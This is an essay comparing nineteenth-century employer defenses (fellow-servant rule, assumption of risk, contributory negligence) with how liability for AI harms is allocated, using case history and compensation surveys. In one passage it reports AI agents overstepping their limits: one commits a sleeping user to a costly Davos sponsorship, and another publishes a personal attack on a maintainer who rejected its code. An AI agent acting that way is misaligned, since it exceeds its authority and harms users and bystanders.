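# Nineteenth-Century Employer Defenses and the Allocation of AI Harm

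## Who pays when a machine injures someone, and why does the answer affect safety?

In the nineteenth century, courts in Britain and the United States allowed employers three defenses that let them avoid paying for many of the injuries machines caused to their workers. The fellow-servant rule freed an employer from liability when a co-worker's carelessness had caused the injury. Assumption of risk barred a claim by a worker who had known of a danger and accepted it. Contributory negligence barred a claim by a worker whose own carelessness had helped cause the accident. Most American states replaced this system between 1911 and 1920 with workers' compensation, which pays for work injuries regardless of fault, according to a history by the economist Fishback.

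AI systems have reopened the question of who should pay. A company that builds or uses one can answer an injured person by pointing to its terms of service, to someone's misuse of the system, or to a person whose job was to watch it. These answers resemble the old employer defenses, but whether they have the same effect depends on who ends up paying and how that affects safety.

### How the law moves a loss

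The victim of an accident bears the loss unless a rule shifts it to someone else. In countries whose legal systems descend from England's, most such rules belong to tort law, which deals with wrongs between private persons. The victim (the plaintiff) sues the alleged wrongdoer (the defendant), must show that the claim is more likely true than not, and usually receives money, called damages, if the suit succeeds. The two need not have had any prior dealings. But private parties can often contract around their tort rights, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*. This matters as much for a chatbot's terms of service as for a mill hand's employment contract.

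Most accident claims rest on negligence, which means the defendant pays only if they failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm. Courts compare the defendant's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, however hard the defendant tried. In the leading case, a farmer learned that his hayrick might catch fire, tried to prevent it, and made things worse. The court accepted that he had honestly done his best but still made him pay for his neighbor's cottages, which the fire destroyed.

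Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm whether or not anyone was careless. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) describes it as a rule courts use mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong, so an employer pays for the harm that employees wrongfully do to others at work, even if the employer hired and supervised them carefully.

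Suppose a cotton mill worker is clearing lint from a stopped machine with open gears when a co-worker across the room starts it without looking, and the worker loses two fingers. In negligence, the worker must show that a reasonable mill owner would have covered the gears or arranged a warning signal. Under strict liability, the worker would need to show only the injury and the machine's part in it. Under vicarious liability, the owner would be liable for the co-worker's carelessness, as he would be if a visiting customer had been injured. The fellow-servant rule prevented workers from holding the owner vicariously liable for a co-worker's carelessness.

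The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the law-reform body for England and Wales, describes an AI counterpart. A hospital uses an AI system to help diagnose patients. One company developed the underlying foundation model, a large general-purpose model, and a contractor trained it further to build the system. A specialist firm helped prepare the data. Suppose the system misses a tumor and a doctor, relying on it, sends the patient home. The hospital probably owes the patient a duty of care, but the patient may struggle to prove negligence if the hospital used the system as its makers intended. It is less clear whether the contractor, the data firm or the model's developer owes the patient anything.

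Vicarious liability covers only part of this case. A panel of English judges, lawyers and academics considered the issue in the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a non-binding legal statement. According to a law firm's summary, Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the panel concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because the system is not a legal person and commits no wrong of its own. The hospital could still be vicariously liable for a doctor who used the system negligently. It may also owe its patients a duty that it cannot delegate, and would then probably have to pay for the AI's error even though it had adopted the tool carefully. Employers owe their workers a similar duty to provide a safe system of work.

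### Who stands where

The deployer, here the hospital, resembles the mill owner because both chose the machine and decided how people would work with it. The developer resembles the machine maker, whose design choices determine many of the risks before anyone turns the machine on. However, no role corresponds exactly.

| In the factory | Nearest AI role | Where the match breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Machine maker | Developer, the firm that builds the system | Often keeps control after the sale and can change or withdraw the system |
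| Employer | Deployer, the organization that puts the system to work | Often does not employ the person harmed |
| Worker at the machine | User, the person who operates the system | May be an employee, a customer or a wrongdoer, and may not be the victim |
| Co-worker | Human overseer, whose job is to catch the system's errors | Watches the machine, while the software does much of what a co-worker once did |
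| Visitor or passer-by | Bystander, whom the system harms without their having used it | A side issue in disputes between employers and workers, but central when AI output reaches strangers |

In the mill, one person was usually the operator, the employee and the victim. AI accidents separate these roles. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) collects several recent incidents involving agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. In one, the victim was the user, a man who had asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He told the organizers he could not pay, they threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. In another incident, a volunteer who maintained a piece of software reported that an agent had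 published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly not read the post before it went out, and the volunteer had not agreed to anything.

The developer and the deployer may be one company, as when a firm offers its own chatbot to the public. When they are separate companies, they can agree by contract how to split the cost of an injury. Control over the system is harder to divide. The Law Commission observes that a hospital can stop using its diagnostic system at any time but may have had little say in the design, while the firm that prepared the training data has no contact with patients but may have considerably influenced the result.

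People also readily blame the software itself, which cannot pay. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 American participants written accounts of AI accidents and asked them, as mock jurors, to divide the fault among victim, deployer, user and AI system. About 36 percent assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that the system was not a legal person and asked for a new division among the other three. In 27 to 73 percent of the cases in which a juror had blamed the AI, depending on how the shift is measured, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user. The participants were online volunteers reading short scenarios, which is very different from sitting through a trial. Still, the results suggest that the deployer may not absorb all the blame first assigned to the AI, and that some of it may fall on the victim.

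### The price of a guard

Shavell cites estimates that shifting losses through lawsuits costs a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim, and concludes that insurance would be the better tool if compensation were the only aim. Much of the justification for liability must therefore come from the accidents it prevents.

Suppose a machine has a 2 percent chance each year of causing a $50,000 injury. The expected loss, or average across many machines like it, is $1,000 a year (0.02 × $50,000). A guard that costs $400 a year removes the risk, so fitting it saves a net $600 a year. A firm that must pay the full loss compares $400 with $1,000 and buys the guard.

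Now suppose victims recover only 20 percent of their losses on average, because some lose in court, some settle for little and others never sue. The firm expects to pay $200 a year for an unguarded machine, and the guard still costs $400, so the firm does without it. Workers bear the remaining $800. The firm need not be callous to make this choice. With these numbers, it stops buying the guard once recovery falls below 40 percent.

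The 20 percent figure is invented, but low recoveries were fairly common. Fishback reports that in samples of fatal work accidents from before workers' compensation, about half the families received something, and those families received about one year's income on average. A court could in principle restore the incentive by raising the award. If one victim in five collects, damages under Shavell's formula are five times the harm, here $250,000, which brings the firm's expected bill back to $1,000.

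Negligence and strict liability both lead the firm to buy the guard in the simple case, provided a court applying negligence can tell that a reasonable firm would have bought it. They differ in who bears the cost of injuries that still happen after reasonable care. Suppose the guard reduces the risk only to half a percent, which leaves $250 a year in expected injuries. Under negligence, a firm that has fitted the guard owes nothing for those injuries, so it will run a machine that earns $500 a year before safety costs, even though the guard and the injuries together cost $650. Under strict liability, the firm would have to pay the whole $650, so it stops running the machine.

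A serious objection to this arithmetic is that workers who know about the open gears can demand $800 a year more to stand beside them, so the firm is back to paying $1,000. Shavell makes a similar point about customers, who would pay less for risky goods if they understood the risks perfectly, so firms would take proper care even without liability. According to Fishback, dangerous jobs did pay somewhat more, but workers had few ways to use the extra wages to buy insurance. The objection holds only to the extent that the people at risk know the danger and can bargain over it. A patient whose scan goes through an AI system is unlikely to know its error rate and has no wage to renegotiate.

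Damages also cannot deter a company from risking a harm far larger than its assets, because the company could not pay them in full. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives this as one reason AI developers should face safety regulation as well as lawsuits.

But suppose the worker at the first machine, with its $400 guard, can prevent the accident with $100 worth of care, by stopping the machine completely before reaching in. The worker's care is now the cheapest precaution, but a worker who will be fully compensated for any injury has no financial reason to take it. The firm, facing a $1,000 loss, buys the guard and spends $300 more than necessary. A rule that denies payment to careless victims would lead the worker to spend the $100 and the firm to save its $400.

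Contributory negligence therefore had a respectable economic argument behind it, and some of the defenses that AI companies raise today may too. The argument is weaker for bodily injury than it appears from the numbers, since money does not restore a lost hand and few people would be careless with their hands just because a court might compensate them. It also assumes that workers can choose to be careful. When a worker's attention lapses, the threat of losing compensation does not prevent the accident and only determines who pays for it. The same doubt applies to an employee who must watch an AI system all day for a rare mistake.

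### The claim under test

The claim is that certain AI contract terms, legal defenses and oversight arrangements move the cost of harm away from those who could have prevented it, as the three defenses did. Terms of service would work like assumption of risk, and accusations of user misuse like contributory negligence. Nominal oversight, meaning human supervision without the time, information or authority to prevent harm, would work like the fellow-servant rule by letting the company blame the supervisor for the victim's injury.

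A harsh contract clause or a legal defense supports the claim only if it reduces what victims actually collect and relieves a party that could have prevented the harm for less than the harm cost. Court decisions are part of the evidence, but most accident claims settle before trial, so a term that no judge has upheld may still lower the offers that victims accept. The best evidence would show that companies test less or leave out safeguards because someone else will bear the loss.

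Several findings would count against it. Courts might refuse to enforce the terms. Victims might recover from the deployer even when they cannot recover from the developer, and the deployer might then recover the money from the developer by contract. Or the user might have been the person who could prevent the harm at the lowest cost, as the worker was in the reversed example. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, doubt that users are typically in that position, because they often cannot detect a defect in an AI agent and could not repair it if they did. They also note that providers who cannot foresee how customers will use their systems do not want to carry a risk they cannot measure.

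Existing law already casts some doubt on the claim. According to Yao, California's AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading the system's autonomy as a standalone defense. In England, a victim's own carelessness can reduce damages but never eliminate them, and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce applies this rule directly to AI. On a $100,000 injury, a victim who was 1 percent at fault recovers $99,000 if the court reduces damages in proportion to fault, but nothing under the old form of contributory negligence.

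Part of the same English statement also supports the claim. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, another law firm's report on the statement, quotes the panel's view that developers and deployers are "highly likely" to be liable for what a system does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. If a bad actor misuses the system, the panel expects developers and deployers to escape liability unless the system was obviously dangerous or they failed to use a power to prevent the misuse when they should have. The more general-purpose the system, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for them to be liable. On that view, the makers of the most widely useful models would have the strongest protection against misuse claims. Few courts have yet had to decide whether the view is right.

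## How did nineteenth-century courts keep injury costs off employers?

Judges created all three defenses without legislation. Contributory negligence came first, in an 1809 English case about a man thrown from his horse. The fellow-servant rule and assumption of risk came from three judgments between 1837 and 1842, one about a butcher's van and two about American railroads. Stein (2003), in *Priestley v. Fowler (1837) and the Emerging Tort of Negligence*, calls the butcher's case the first known recorded decision in which an employee sued an employer over a work injury. Because they had so little precedent, the judges reasoned openly about what would happen if they let such claims succeed.

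### The butcher's van

On May 30, 1835, Thomas Fowler, a butcher in the English town of Market Deeping, sent his servant Charles Priestley to sell mutton, with another servant, William Beeton, driving the van. Stein reconstructs the journey from local newspapers. Four horses could not move the load. Beeton told Fowler he ought to be ashamed of sending it out, and Fowler called him a damned fool. Near Peterborough the two servants heard a crack and had an innkeeper inspect the van by lantern light, but he found nothing wrong. Soon afterward the front axle gave way. About four hundredweight of mutton fell on Priestley, breaking his thigh and dislocating his shoulder, and he lay at the inn for nineteen weeks.

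The trial judge told the jurors to find for Priestley if Fowler's "pigheadedness" in overloading the van had caused the accident, and they awarded Priestley £100. Fowler's lawyer then argued that the claim had no legal basis even if all its allegations were true. In *Priestley v Fowler* (1837), the Court of Exchequer accepted that argument and overturned the award.

Lord Abinger, who gave the judgment, worried about where liability would stop. If a master had to answer to his servants for the state of his carriage, he would also have to answer for the coachmaker, the harness-maker and a drunken coachman, and a servant could sue him because the chambermaid had put the servant in a damp bed. Abinger added that a servant may refuse work he thinks dangerous and usually knows the danger as well as his master does. He thought Priestley probably knew better than Fowler whether the van was overloaded.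 He also believed that servants who could sue would be less careful and watch each other less closely, and that their vigilance protected them better than damages could.

Stein argues that English courts created the fellow-servant rule, or doctrine of common employment, only in 1850, in a railway case called *Hutchinson*, although lawyers have long traced it to this earlier case. Stein reads the earlier case as a failed attempt to make masters owe their servants a duty of care. The record of the arguments supports this reading, since neither side argued at any stage that a co-worker's carelessness had caused the accident. But Abinger's examples of the chambermaid and coachman show that he had careless co-workers in mind. He also left room for later claims by accepting that a master must provide for a servant's safety as well as the master's knowledge allows, and by declining to decide what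 would happen if the master knew of a defect and the servant did not.

### Murray and Farwell

In May 1837 James Murray was on his second or third trip as a fireman for the South Carolina Railroad, at a dollar a day, when a horse appeared beside the track. In testimony recorded in OpenJurist's *26 S.C.L*, a volume of the state's law reports, the other fireman swore that he touched the engineer on the back and pointed to the horse, and that Murray called out to stop because they were in danger. The engineer shut off the steam late, then opened it fully when the horse was a few feet away. The engine ran off the rails, and Murray's leg broke between the engine and the tender. The train's conductor would not say that anyone was to blame, but he admitted having said that he would not ride with this engineer, who he thought drove too fast over parts of the line.

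In *Murray v. South Carolina Railroad* (1841), the state's highest court set aside a jury's award of $1,500 to Murray. According to the dissent by Judge O'Neall, who had presided at the trial, the majority compared a locomotive to a ship, whose sailors could not sue the owners over a captain's neglect, and thought liability would be bad policy. The company had argued that a worker with nobody to sue would be more careful and would press his workmates to be careful too. O'Neall thought instead that a railroad would take more care the more it had to pay. He also believed that if Murray had hired out a slave to the railroad as a fireman and the slave had lost his leg, the company would have had to pay Murray for the damage, as it would for any hired property. He found it strange that the law should protect a man's goods better than his body.

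If the other fireman told the truth, Murray watched his co-worker, the engineer, and warned him of the danger, as the company argued a worker should. But the engineer commanded the firemen, so Murray could only warn him.

A year later Lemuel Shaw, chief justice of Massachusetts, wrote the opinion that most American courts came to follow. Nicholas Farwell drove passenger trains between Boston and Worcester for two dollars a day. On October 30, 1837, a switchman named Whitcomb allegedly left a switch in the wrong position, Farwell's engine ran off the track, and a wheel crushed Farwell's right hand. The railroad denied that Whitcomb had been careless, but both sides agreed to assume he had been, so that the court could decide the legal question. They also agreed that Whitcomb was generally careful and that Farwell knew this.

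In *Nicholas Farwell vs. The Boston and Worcester Rail Road Corporation* (1842), Shaw accepted that an employer must pay when an employee carelessly injures a stranger. But Farwell had a contract with the railroad, and Shaw reasoned that any right to compensation had to come from that contract. The contract did not mention injuries, and Shaw gave two reasons why the law should not read such a right into it.

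His wage argument was that a person who takes a job accepts its ordinary risks, and that the law presumes the pay reflects them. He counted a co-worker's carelessness among the ordinary risks of railroad work. Farwell earned the usual engineer's wage, which was more than he had earned as a machinist.

Shaw thought that having workers watch one another would prevent more accidents than giving them a right to sue their employer. When several people work on one enterprise, he reasoned, each can observe the others, report misconduct, and leave if the employer does nothing about it. He pointed out that the law already made carriers pay for lost goods and innkeepers for their guests' baggage, and explained those rules as "throwing the risk upon those who can best guard against it." By his reasoning, workers were in the best position to guard against one another's misconduct.

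Farwell's lawyers objected that an engineer cannot supervise a switchman miles away. Shaw replied that courts had no workable way to separate one department from another. Men at separate fires in a blacksmith's shop may work independently a few feet apart, he reasoned, while men working on the same rope may be hundreds of feet apart. He then conceded that the employer's immunity did not depend only on the worker's ability to protect himself. If one company had owned the track and another the trains, he thought, Farwell might have been able to sue the track company for the same mistake by the same switchman.

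That concession weakens the watching argument considerably. Farwell could see the switch equally well whether there was one owner or two, so a rule about who can best prevent accidents would have treated the two cases alike. Only the contract separated them, so the decision had to depend mostly on the wage argument.

### What the two arguments assume

As with extra pay for working beside open gears, the wage argument holds only if workers know the danger, including the chance that someone they have never met will make a mistake, and can bargain for pay to cover it. The only evidence about wages and risk in *Farwell* was that engineers earned more than machinists. But the higher wage may have had little to do with risk, because driving a locomotive takes different skills, and Shaw noted that the railroad paid its workers according to their labor and skill as well as their duties.

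Shaw's premise had some basis in fact. Ranney (2021), in *The Burdens of All*, cites research showing that some railroads paid a premium for dangerous jobs and that some kept injured men on or covered part of their medical bills. But even a fair premium would compensate an injured worker only if he could use it to buy insurance. Suppose an engineer has a 1 percent chance each year of losing a hand, and the injury would cost him $3,000, or five years' pay at two dollars a day for 300 days a year. A premium of $30 a year, or ten cents a day, would match his expected loss. If he lost the hand after two years, the time Farwell had worked for the railroad, he would have collected $60 toward a $3,000 loss.

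The argument that workers could protect themselves by watching one another depends on three powers that many workers lacked. A worker must be able to see what his co-workers are doing, complain without being punished, and leave without losing more than the danger justified. Farwell was poorly placed to watch the switchman because he was on a moving engine and the switch was somewhere ahead of him. The superintendent who had appointed both men traveled the line very often and sometimes rode on the engine. He was better placed than Farwell to notice a careless switchman and presumably had more power to remove one. An engineer who quit lost his wages at once and could expect the next railroad to claim the same immunity.

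### The rider at Derby

Contributory negligence began outside employment law. In *Butterfield v. Forrester* (King's Bench, 1809), a man repairing his house in Derby had put a pole across part of the road. At about eight o'clock on an August evening, Butterfield left a public house, rode off very fast, hit the pole and fell with his horse. A witness said the pole was still visible from a hundred yards away, and there was no evidence that Butterfield was drunk.

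The jury found for the man who had put up the pole, and the judges refused a new trial. Lord Ellenborough held that a plaintiff in such a case must show both that the defendant's fault had put the obstruction in the road and that the plaintiff had taken ordinary care to avoid it. The trial judge thought the accident was entirely Butterfield's own fault, so the court did not need to decide what should happen when both sides share the blame. But under Ellenborough's rule, a plaintiff who was only partly to blame would also recover nothing.

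According to Ranney, American courts relied more on their own decisions, including *Hartfield v. Roper* (1839). A sleigh seriously injured a two-year-old who had wandered onto a road near Utica, New York. The court blamed the parents for leaving the child unsupervised, attributed their negligence to him, and denied him damages.

As employers used it, contributory negligence overlapped with assumption of risk, but either defense alone could defeat a worker's claim. A brakeman who did his job perfectly could still lose through assumption of risk if he knew the line was dangerous. If he was unaware of the danger but would have noticed it had he been paying attention, he could lose through contributory negligence.

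Assumption of risk also expanded beyond the ordinary dangers that Shaw had described. Metzenbaum and Schwartz, in *Defenses Under the F.E.L.A* (1956), trace two versions of the defense. In one, the worker had agreed to the usual dangers of the job when he was hired. The other came from the Latin maxim *volenti non fit injuria*, meaning that a person who consents to something cannot complain of it as an injury. Under this version, some courts held that a worker who stayed in a job knowing that his employer was breaking a safety statute had accepted the danger the statute was meant to remove. Other courts refused to extend the defense to statutory violations.

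### One accident, three defenses

Suppose a brakeman has worked for six months on a railroad line with rotten ties and worn switches. One evening a switchman leaves a switch half open, and the brakeman's car jumps the track while he is leaning out to look ahead. He falls, loses a foot, and sues the railroad.

| The brakeman's argument | The railroad's answer | Defense |
|---|---|---|
| The switchman was careless | The switchman was his co-worker | Fellow-servant rule |
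| The railroad let the track and switches decay | He knew the condition of the line and kept working | Assumption of risk |
| He did not know that this switch was dangerous | A careful brakeman would have noticed it, or would not have leaned out | Contributory negligence |

The brakeman cannot easily avoid one defense without exposing himself to another. If he blames the switchman, he loses under the fellow-servant rule, so he blames the railroad for the track instead. To prove the railroad negligent, he shows that the track's defects were so obvious that any manager should have known about them, but the same evidence suggests that he knew about them too. If he denies it, the railroad can ask why he missed such obvious defects.

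The injured worker had to defeat all three defenses, while the railroad needed only one to succeed. If he had an even chance against each, and the chances were independent, his chance of winning would have been one in eight. In real cases the odds varied, and they were not independent because a single fact could support two defenses.

Metzenbaum and Schwartz observe that lawyers and judges came to use the defenses almost interchangeably, since any one of them was enough to defeat the claim. In Murray's case, the railroad argued mainly that the engineer was a co-worker, but also that Murray had been careless in not putting down the brake. The other fireman had testified that he would not have thought it his duty to do so without an order.

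The brakeman would also have had trouble suing the maker of the switch. In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), an English court refused to let people sue manufacturers they had no contract with. It used *Priestley* to support its decision, reasoning that a coachman hurt by a broken carriage could not sue his own master, so it would be odd to let him sue the coachmaker.

### The exceptions judges made

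The fellow-servant rule, which kept employers from being held liable when one worker injured another, had a flaw when applied to corporations. Metzenbaum and Schwartz wrote that "the larger the shop or plant, the less the liability." A butcher who overloads his own van is personally at fault, but a railroad company can act only through people, and nearly all of them are someone's co-workers. Taken literally, the rule meant that a company with enough managers would never be negligent toward its workers.

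Some courts responded by treating certain managers as the employer. Lawyers called such a manager a vice-principal, and his negligence counted as the company's own. Ohio pioneered a version that covered anyone who commanded the injured worker. In the Ohio Supreme Court's *Little Miami Railroad v. Stevens* (1851), the company had changed the place where its trains passed each other, and two trains collided on the day the change took effect. The court let Stevens, an engineer, recover for the negligence of the conductor who was his superior. Three years later it did the same for a brakeman, reasoning that workers should not bear losses from carelessness they could not control.

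Judge Warden, in that later case, thought the distinction made little sense. He reasoned that the conductor who gives orders and the brakeman who obeys them are both agents of the company, and neither is the company itself. He would have made the railroad liable whatever the careless employee's rank, which would have effectively abolished the fellow-servant rule. Other states rejected the superior-servant exception. Indiana tried a different limit, applying the rule only to workers in the same department, a line Shaw had thought impossible to draw.

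Outcomes under these exceptions depended heavily on the facts. In *Fort v. Union Pac. R. Co.* (1871), a foreman had ordered a boy to do dangerous work outside his normal duties, and the Circuit Court for the District of Nebraska held the railroad liable. Neither of Shaw's arguments applied, because the boy had not taken the job knowing of that risk and could not supervise the foreman who gave him orders.

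A more widely accepted exception required employers to take reasonable care to provide safe equipment and competent co-workers. Shaw had expressly left open whether a railroad would be liable for a defective engine. In *Ryan v. Cumberland Valley R.R.* (1854), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania was hostile to such liability. It saw no reason to guarantee a woodchopper that his axe head would stay on, and thought that a man who ran a machine ought to know when it was out of order. But American courts increasingly imposed the duty, and a company could not avoid it by giving the job to an inspector and then calling the inspector a fellow servant.

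Because of this duty, the outcome of a case could depend on what the worker argued. Murray might have argued that the railroad was careless to employ an engineer whom its own conductor refused to ride with, rather than that the engineer was careless on the day. He would then have had to prove that the company knew or should have known about the engineer's driving. A worker hurt by a normally reliable man's single mistake, as Farwell was, could not make this argument. The duty also required only reasonable care, so a worker hurt by a hidden defect that a proper inspection would have missed could not recover damages.

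An employer's promise to repair a defect limited assumption of risk. In *Hough v. Railway Co.* (1879), an engineer had complained about a defective cowcatcher, the frame at the front of a locomotive that pushes obstacles off the track, and the railroad's officers had promised to fix it. Before they did, the defect caused the engine to run off the track, and escaping steam scalded him to death. The US Supreme Court held that a worker could rely on such a promise for a reasonable time without assuming the risk. After that time, staying on the job could again count as accepting it. The exception protected workers who reported defects, as Shaw had wanted them to, but it did not help a man whose foreman just told him to get back to work.

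Judges also softened contributory negligence. Ranney describes an 1852 Vermont case in which a train killed a horse that had strayed onto the track. The court held that the owner's earlier carelessness would not bar his claim if the engineer could still have avoided the collision by taking reasonable care, a principle later known as last clear chance. Georgia's highest court went further in 1859 and allowed a plaintiff who was less careless than the defendant to recover reduced damages. Few states followed Georgia. Some judges feared that nobody could divide fault accurately, and others did not want to give juries that much power.

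None of this helped a worker who was hurt when a coworker of equal rank made an ordinary mistake with sound equipment. In states that kept the fellow-servant rule, that worker could not recover damages from the employer until the legislature changed the law.

### Why did judges adopt these rules?

The best-known explanation is that courts were subsidizing industry. Morton Horwitz argued in *The Transformation of American Law* (1977) that judges before the Civil War reshaped private law to favor economic development, and in 1967 Lawrence Friedman and Jack Ladinsky had made a similar argument about work accidents. They relied on the timing of the rules, which arrived with the railroads, and on what judges wrote about the consequences of liability. In the Ohio case decided in favor of Stevens, for example, Ranney reports that the dissenting judge feared injured workers would "grasp the treasures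 of the company" and live on the proceeds.

The timing fits the two American railroad cases well but *Priestley* poorly. Friedman and Ladinsky connected that judgment to the onrush of the industrial revolution, according to Stein, but the defendant was a butcher who went bankrupt before the appeal was over, and Abinger's examples came from a gentleman's household. Seven years after Farwell lost, Shaw held in the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *McElroy v. Nashua & Lowell Railroad* (1849) that a railroad owed its passengers "the most exact care and diligence." A judge who simply wanted to keep railroads' costs down would have been more lenient in that case. The defenses did reduce what employers owed, but that does not establish that the judges adopted them for that purpose.

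In *A Theory of Negligence* (1972), Richard Posner, a founder of the economic analysis of law, argued instead that nineteenth-century accident law tended to place losses on the people who could prevent them most cheaply. On this view, the fellow-servant rule encouraged workers to report careless colleagues, and the exception for incompetent co-workers made the employer pay once it had reason to act. Posner compared a sample of more than 1,500 American appellate decisions from 1875 to 1905 with what an efficient system would have required. He later developed his account with the economist William Landes.

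Shaw's opinion gives this theory some direct support, since he said he was looking for the rule that would best promote everyone's safety. But showing that the rules prevented accidents would require accident figures from workplaces with and without them, not just a match between court decisions and an economic model. Shaw and O'Neall shared a concern for safety but reached opposite conclusions, and neither had any figures. The model also fits poorly with the case of a worker like Farwell, who had little chance of observing the man who injured him.

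John Fabian Witt, in *The Accidental Republic* (2004), places more weight on beliefs about free labor, the idea that an independent worker makes his own bargains and answers for his own safety. The evidence comes from the language of legal opinions and treatises, and from the wider politics of work at the time. *Ryan* is an especially clear example. The Pennsylvania judges described master and servant as "equal before the law" and equally able to look after themselves. They thought that requiring the master to protect the servant would make the servant a dependent, like a child or a feudal villein. Their prediction that large corporations would write such a duty out of their contracts, leaving it to burden mostly small employers, suggests that helping the railroads was not the court's main aim.

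Cases involving slaves test these explanations. Southern courts applied the fellow-servant rule to white workers, but Ranney notes that several refused to apply it to slaves whose owners had hired them out. In *Scudder v. Woodbridge* (1846), the Georgia court reasoned that a slave did not dare interfere with a careless co-worker. This suggests that the judges took seriously the free worker's supposed power to object and quit, and it shows that they would sometimes make a business pay. A company might have to pay for a slave's lost leg when a free fireman could get nothing for the same injury, but the money went to the slave's owner, whose loss the courts were recognizing.

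Gary Schwartz challenged the subsidy theory by reading far more ordinary cases than its supporters had. He studied accident decisions from New Hampshire and California in a 1981 article, and from Delaware, Maryland and South Carolina in one from 1989. He concluded that courts applied negligence law quite strictly to railroads and other industries, and that they showed concern for victims. His findings are strong evidence against the claim that accident law as a whole favored business, but weaker evidence about employers' defenses, because much of the sympathy he found was for passengers and others who did not work for the defendant.

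The two sides therefore conflict less than they appear to. Shaw's court was strict with railroads when they injured passengers and lenient when they injured their own engineers. Free-labor beliefs best explain the rules on work injuries, including why they benefited a butcher as much as a railroad, why the worker's contract mattered so much, and why some courts treated slaves differently. Those beliefs also suited employers, who did not need to persuade a judge to subsidize them if the judge already believed that Farwell had been paid for the risk to his hand.

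## What did injured workers receive under these rules?

Most families of men who died in work accidents received either nothing from the employer or less than one year of the man's earnings. Court reports leave out everyone who settled or never sued, so the better evidence is a set of surveys from the years before workers' compensation, in which state commissions and private investigators tried to trace every death in an area. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation*, combined these surveys with the records of one coal company.

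| Sample | Families | Received nothing | Average payment, in years of earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota, 1909–10 | 45 | 22.2% | 1.12 |
| Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, 1906–07 | 165 | 26.1% | 0.47 |
| Stonega coal mines, Virginia, 1916–18 | 44 | 29.4% | 0.41 |
| Erie County, New York, 1907–08 | 60 | 35.0% | 0.69 |
| Manhattan, before 1910 | 48 | 37.5% | 0.78 |
| Pennsylvania, 1914 | 128 | 53.1% | 0.34 |
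| Illinois, before 1911 | 274 | 60.9% | 0.58 |
| New York State commission, before 1910 | 111 | not reported | 0.56 |
| Average, weighted by sample size | | 44.5% | 0.56 |

The average payments count families who received nothing as zeros. The dead were all men, and most samples covered only married men. Fishback and Kantor left out most railroad workers because federal laws of 1906 and 1908 had already changed the rules for those on interstate lines. The figures therefore cannot show how the families of men like Murray and Farwell fared. Fishback and Kantor also dropped cases with unknown payments. Most of those were lawsuits still under way, so the averages may miss some large awards.

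On average, employers replaced about 3 to 6 percent of a dead man's future wages, which were worth ten to twenty times his annual earnings, depending on the interest rate. About 9 percent of families in the Minnesota sample received more than four years' earnings, or roughly $2,000, but fewer than 1 percent did in three other samples. For two-thirds of families in the 1914 Pennsylvania sample, expenses from the accident exceeded what the employer paid.

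Records of nonfatal injuries are much less complete than records of deaths, because neither workers nor employers had much reason to report them. A worker who expected no payment risked being seen as a troublemaker, and an employer risked a visit from the factory inspector. Fishback and Kantor (2000) report in *A Prelude to the Welfare State* that Ohio recorded 795 serious injuries in 1910 and 7,344 in 1912, after it had tightened its reporting rules and set up workers' compensation. Recorded deaths rose only from 163 to 195.

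In the surveys of nonfatal injuries, about 40 percent of workers received nothing, and the true share was probably higher. In Kansas City in 1916, workers with permanent partial disabilities who received anything got, on average, more than twice their reported losses. But those losses were mainly medical bills and wages missed during recovery, so a man could be compensated for all of them and still be much poorer for having lost a hand.

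### A year of deaths in Pittsburgh

For *Work-Accidents and the Law*, the lawyer Crystal Eastman (1910) used coroner's files to record all 526 work deaths in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, between July 1906 and June 1907. She and her staff, who included an Italian and a Slavic investigator, then looked for the families of the dead and asked what they had received. They tried to check the answers against employers' records, but saw them in only a third of cases. For injuries, she used three months of hospital records covering 509 people.

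She could trace the cases of 235 married men who had been killed. Their families received nothing in 59 cases and $100 or less in another 65, about enough for a funeral. Only 48 families had definitely received more than $500, which was roughly a year's income for the lowest-paid of the dead. Among the injured, eleven men had lost an eye, and none of them received more than $200. The most anyone received for losing a leg was $225.

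Eastman also followed 132 of the bereaved families for about eighteen months. More than fifty of the widows took jobs within a year, and 22 children left school to work. Pittsburgh does not seem to have been unusual. According to *Work Accidents and Employers' Liability* (1910), Speaking While Female's text of a speech Eastman gave in St. Louis, a New York commission looked at 236 deaths and found that more than half of the dependent families had received nothing beyond funeral expenses.

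One widow in Eastman's study turned down a settlement. Her husband, whom the book calls Adam Rogalas, earned $1.60 a day at a grain elevator company. In October 1906 a floor stacked with bags of grain collapsed and killed him, and a building inspector testified that the floor's supports were obviously inadequate. The widow said the company's claim agent offered her $400, or 250 days of her husband's pay. She sued for $20,000 instead. While she waited for the trial, she took in washing, begged at the door of her church, and gave birth to a fifth child. At the trial, the judge told the jury to find for the company.

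### Why most claims never reached a judge

Few families went to trial. In the Minnesota study, the parties settled 89 percent of fatal cases out of court, along with 78 percent of permanent partial disability cases and 99 percent of temporary disability cases.

Delay was one reason. Eastman reports that a case in a crowded district usually waited two or three years for trial, and that an appeal could extend the wait to five. A company could wait, and might even benefit, because the worker had to prove negligence and witnesses' memories faded. Those witnesses were usually the worker's foreman and co-workers, who still depended on the company for their wages. Mary Conyngton, a federal researcher whom Fishback and Kantor quote, interviewed bereaved families in Pennsylvania. Many had decided not to press a claim because they did not want to make a powerful enemy and thought witnesses would be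 afraid to testify.

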